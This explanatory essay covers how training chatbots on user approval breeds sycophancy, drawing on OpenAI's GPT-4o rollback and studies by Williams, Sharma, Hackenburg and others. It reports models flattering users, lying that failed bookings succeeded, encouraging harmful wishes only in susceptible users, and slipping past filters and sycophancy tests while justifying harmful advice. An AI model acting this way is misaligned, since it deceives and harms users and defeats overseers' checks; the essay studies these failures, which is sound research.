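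ChatGPT's users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts, explains how these ratings entered the training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs ratings, which is often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

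OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. (Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear.) The company has not published the weights, but a simplified formula shows how a small change could have a large effect:

$$R=R_{\text{primary}}+w\,P(\text{thumbs up})$$

Suppose somebody asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. If the thumbs-up weight *w* is 0.4, the honest reply has the higher total score, 1.00 to 0.96, but if *w* is 0.6, the flattering reply does, 1.14 to 1.10. Training then pushes the model towards flattery whenever a similar choice comes up.

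### Good test results and a bad launch

OpenAI tested the new model on standard sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the staff who test each model by talking to it said that its behaviour felt slightly off. No test before launch measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had only these staff members' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it decided to launch the model.

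The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem. It compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but thumbs ratings had also been used to train the model. A model trained to get thumbs up should do well on such a test whether or not its replies have improved.

The new version reached all users on Friday 25 April. When a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", it replied, "That's incredibly powerful," according to Fortune. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

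OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The second account added that OpenAI would test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if A/B results were good.

### Return visits

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details missing from the company's accounts. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update, and one called HH stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees said its users were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered people and was too eager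 to keep the conversation going.

As with A/B tests of feeds, choosing among finished models in this way could favour one that got users into the habit of using it, even if its training took no account of users' behaviour a day or more later.

The rollback was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. It is impossible to tell from case reports how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

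In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for. It said it had changed how it used feedback and added reminders to take breaks. It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are a better measure than clicks, for the reason Bing's engineers discovered with searches. But HH also raised return visits, so they can't be used to tell a useful assistant from a flattering one.

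GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that month, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. In the Wall Street Journal story *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that two months later Altman asked for "better use of user signals", and that he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback. One person who had worked on GPT-4o recalled that the method produced a "'wow' bump" in daily users.

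Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of users still chose it every day, and Fortune (2026) reports that many of them protested. OpenAI still presents daily and weekly users as evidence of its growth, but ChatGPT missed the company's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

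### Writing the reply as well as choosing it

ChatGPT writes each reply for the person who asked, while X's feed can only show posts that already exist. If people reward a certain kind of praise, training can add a little of it to replies on every subject. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a way to train language models on real-world engagement, and warns that a model trained only on engagement may learn to write clickbait.

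A language model has also learned broad patterns in how people talk and react, because it was trained to predict an enormous amount of human writing. A feed has little data on new users until they click on something, but a chatbot can answer a single anxious message with the reassurance the user hopes for, because its training data contain many similar exchanges.

A chatbot also receives much more information than a feed. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, a 200-letter message would carry about 200 bits, more than twice as much as a yes-or-no record of someone's reactions to a thousand posts. Much of that information is about spelling, grammar or household problems, but some can be about what the person believes, which a feed hardly ever observes.

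The chatbot's training loop is slower than a feed's. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affect ChatGPT's behaviour only when OpenAI trains a new version, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. Within a conversation, ChatGPT adapts to each message without retraining.

### Training on simulated approval

Five months before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model to write more like its best-rated conversations and less like its worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations.

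| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Say that it had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a first risky act, such as smoking | Enjoying the act after going ahead | Leave out the risks |
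| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the advice setting, the model could raise its later ratings by changing what the user did, much like user tampering in recommenders.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users prefer good advice and left a minority susceptible to encouragement. They also gave the model a short description of each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes and give everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

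A hypothetical example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose 98% of users give a thumbs up to good advice 70% of the time and to harmful encouragement 20% of the time. For the other 2%, the figures are 30% and 90%.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 21.4% |
| Gives everyone good advice | 69.2% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 70.4% |

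Users in the majority rate encouragement down only when they receive it themselves, so their ratings do not protect the minority. An A/B test with about 23,000 ratings in each group could detect the extra 1.2 points, and they would count as an improvement.

The model did this even though Williams and colleagues counted rewards over only one or two exchanges. Extending the horizon to as many as ten exchanges did not make the harm much worse, which they attributed to unstable training. Their result shows that manipulation doesn't need a long horizon, but it doesn't establish how much a long one would add.

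As with the simulated recommenders, the designers chose how the users behave, so the experiment can't show how many real people reward harmful replies.

### Safeguards that fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This reduced the harm in therapy conversations only a little, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data.

The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter flagged most harmful replies, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that got through.

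Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original, probably because the test questions were unlike what those users wrote. Adding safety examples improved the scores but didn't make the therapy conversations much safer. Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably reveal the harm either, because the model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

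In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models and a different training method. Larger models learned less harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but more of it in the advice and political settings. They seemed to respond well to explicit warnings, such as an instruction to act as a therapist, but they were also better at exploiting subtle cues, such as a message whose tone suggested that the user wanted approval.

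The training method matters because a model can only learn from replies it writes. Williams and colleagues took 160 conversations per round and kept the ten best-rated and the ten worst-rated, so a rare but popular harmful reply could enter the training. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, which gave rare replies less influence. Safety training then gave some protection, because some models hardly ever wrote the harmful reply to begin with. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots are thought to have, and their users were also simulated.

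### What real users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at real ratings of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting someone's messages to a partner. The most common kind of severe case, which risked distorting beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

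In a separate set of over 500,000 rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but below average where they had acted on Claude's words, often because they regretted sending a message it had drafted. We should expect this of a short-term signal, because people can notice that a message was badly received, but someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to complain about it. The comparison is observational, so it can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

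Instead of training directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, companies often train a preference model to predict which replies people prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among up to 32 replies to difficult prompts, the share of disempowering replies did not change much. Raw approval ratings would suggest a worse result, but this preference model still did not correct the problem.

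Randomized experiments show that flattery itself raises approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot trusted it more, were more inclined to use it again, and were 10% less willing to repair the conflict. A company that removes the flattery loses some of that approval. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated an objective chatbot 3.66 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one.

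*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most were randomly assigned to discuss personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent just as much time with other people.

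They also felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed. The researchers erased its memory after every conversation, so it couldn't have built up knowledge of each person, and the same agreeable manner each time was enough to produce the effect.

### How much it helps to know the person

A chatbot might need to know a person better to change their mind than to please them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations averaged nine minutes, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

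The researchers personalized some conversations in three ways. They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations labelled with such information, or used the information to pick its replies. The last two methods also used nine facts about the participant, such as age, gender and party.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Personalization, average of the three methods | 0.4 |
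| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect, open models | 2.3 |
| The same, companies' own models | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |

No method of personalization added more than one point. Instructions based on psychological theories, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The more checkable claims a model made, the more persuasive it was.

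This is good evidence that a machine can shift opinions without a detailed model of the individual. It doesn't show that knowing the person is useless, because even the models without personal data could read what the participant wrote and respond to it. Conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, and some of that advantage may come from adapting to the listener. A chatbot could also learn much more from years of someone's conversations than from nine facts and a short statement of opinion.

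The method that chose replies by their predicted effect closely resembles a feed. Hackenburg and colleagues used over 56,000 earlier conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. If the true effects of the candidates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the predictions have a correlation *r* with them, the expected gain over a random candidate is about

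$$1.63\,r\,\sigma$$

for 12 candidates. Twenty candidates raise the 1.63 only to 1.87. The gain is also small if the candidates are all alike, which may be why the method added less to the companies' own models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models write more consistent replies.

This model was trained on surveys of what people believed, unlike X's ranking model, so it could rank replies by their effect on opinion. But the system did not measure a participant's opinion during the conversation, so it could not check whether its last reply had worked.

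As a side effect, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence. That version was also less accurate overall than the August 2024 version. Its date suggests that it was GG, the version OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling one model to make things up produced more false claims but no significant gain in persuasion.

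A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42% of the initial change. Repetition could make up for the fading. If a monthly conversation added 10 points and 60% of the total shift faded between conversations, the shift would level off at about 17 points after each conversation and 7 before the next. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first and that people would keep having them. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether many people would hold long political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey.
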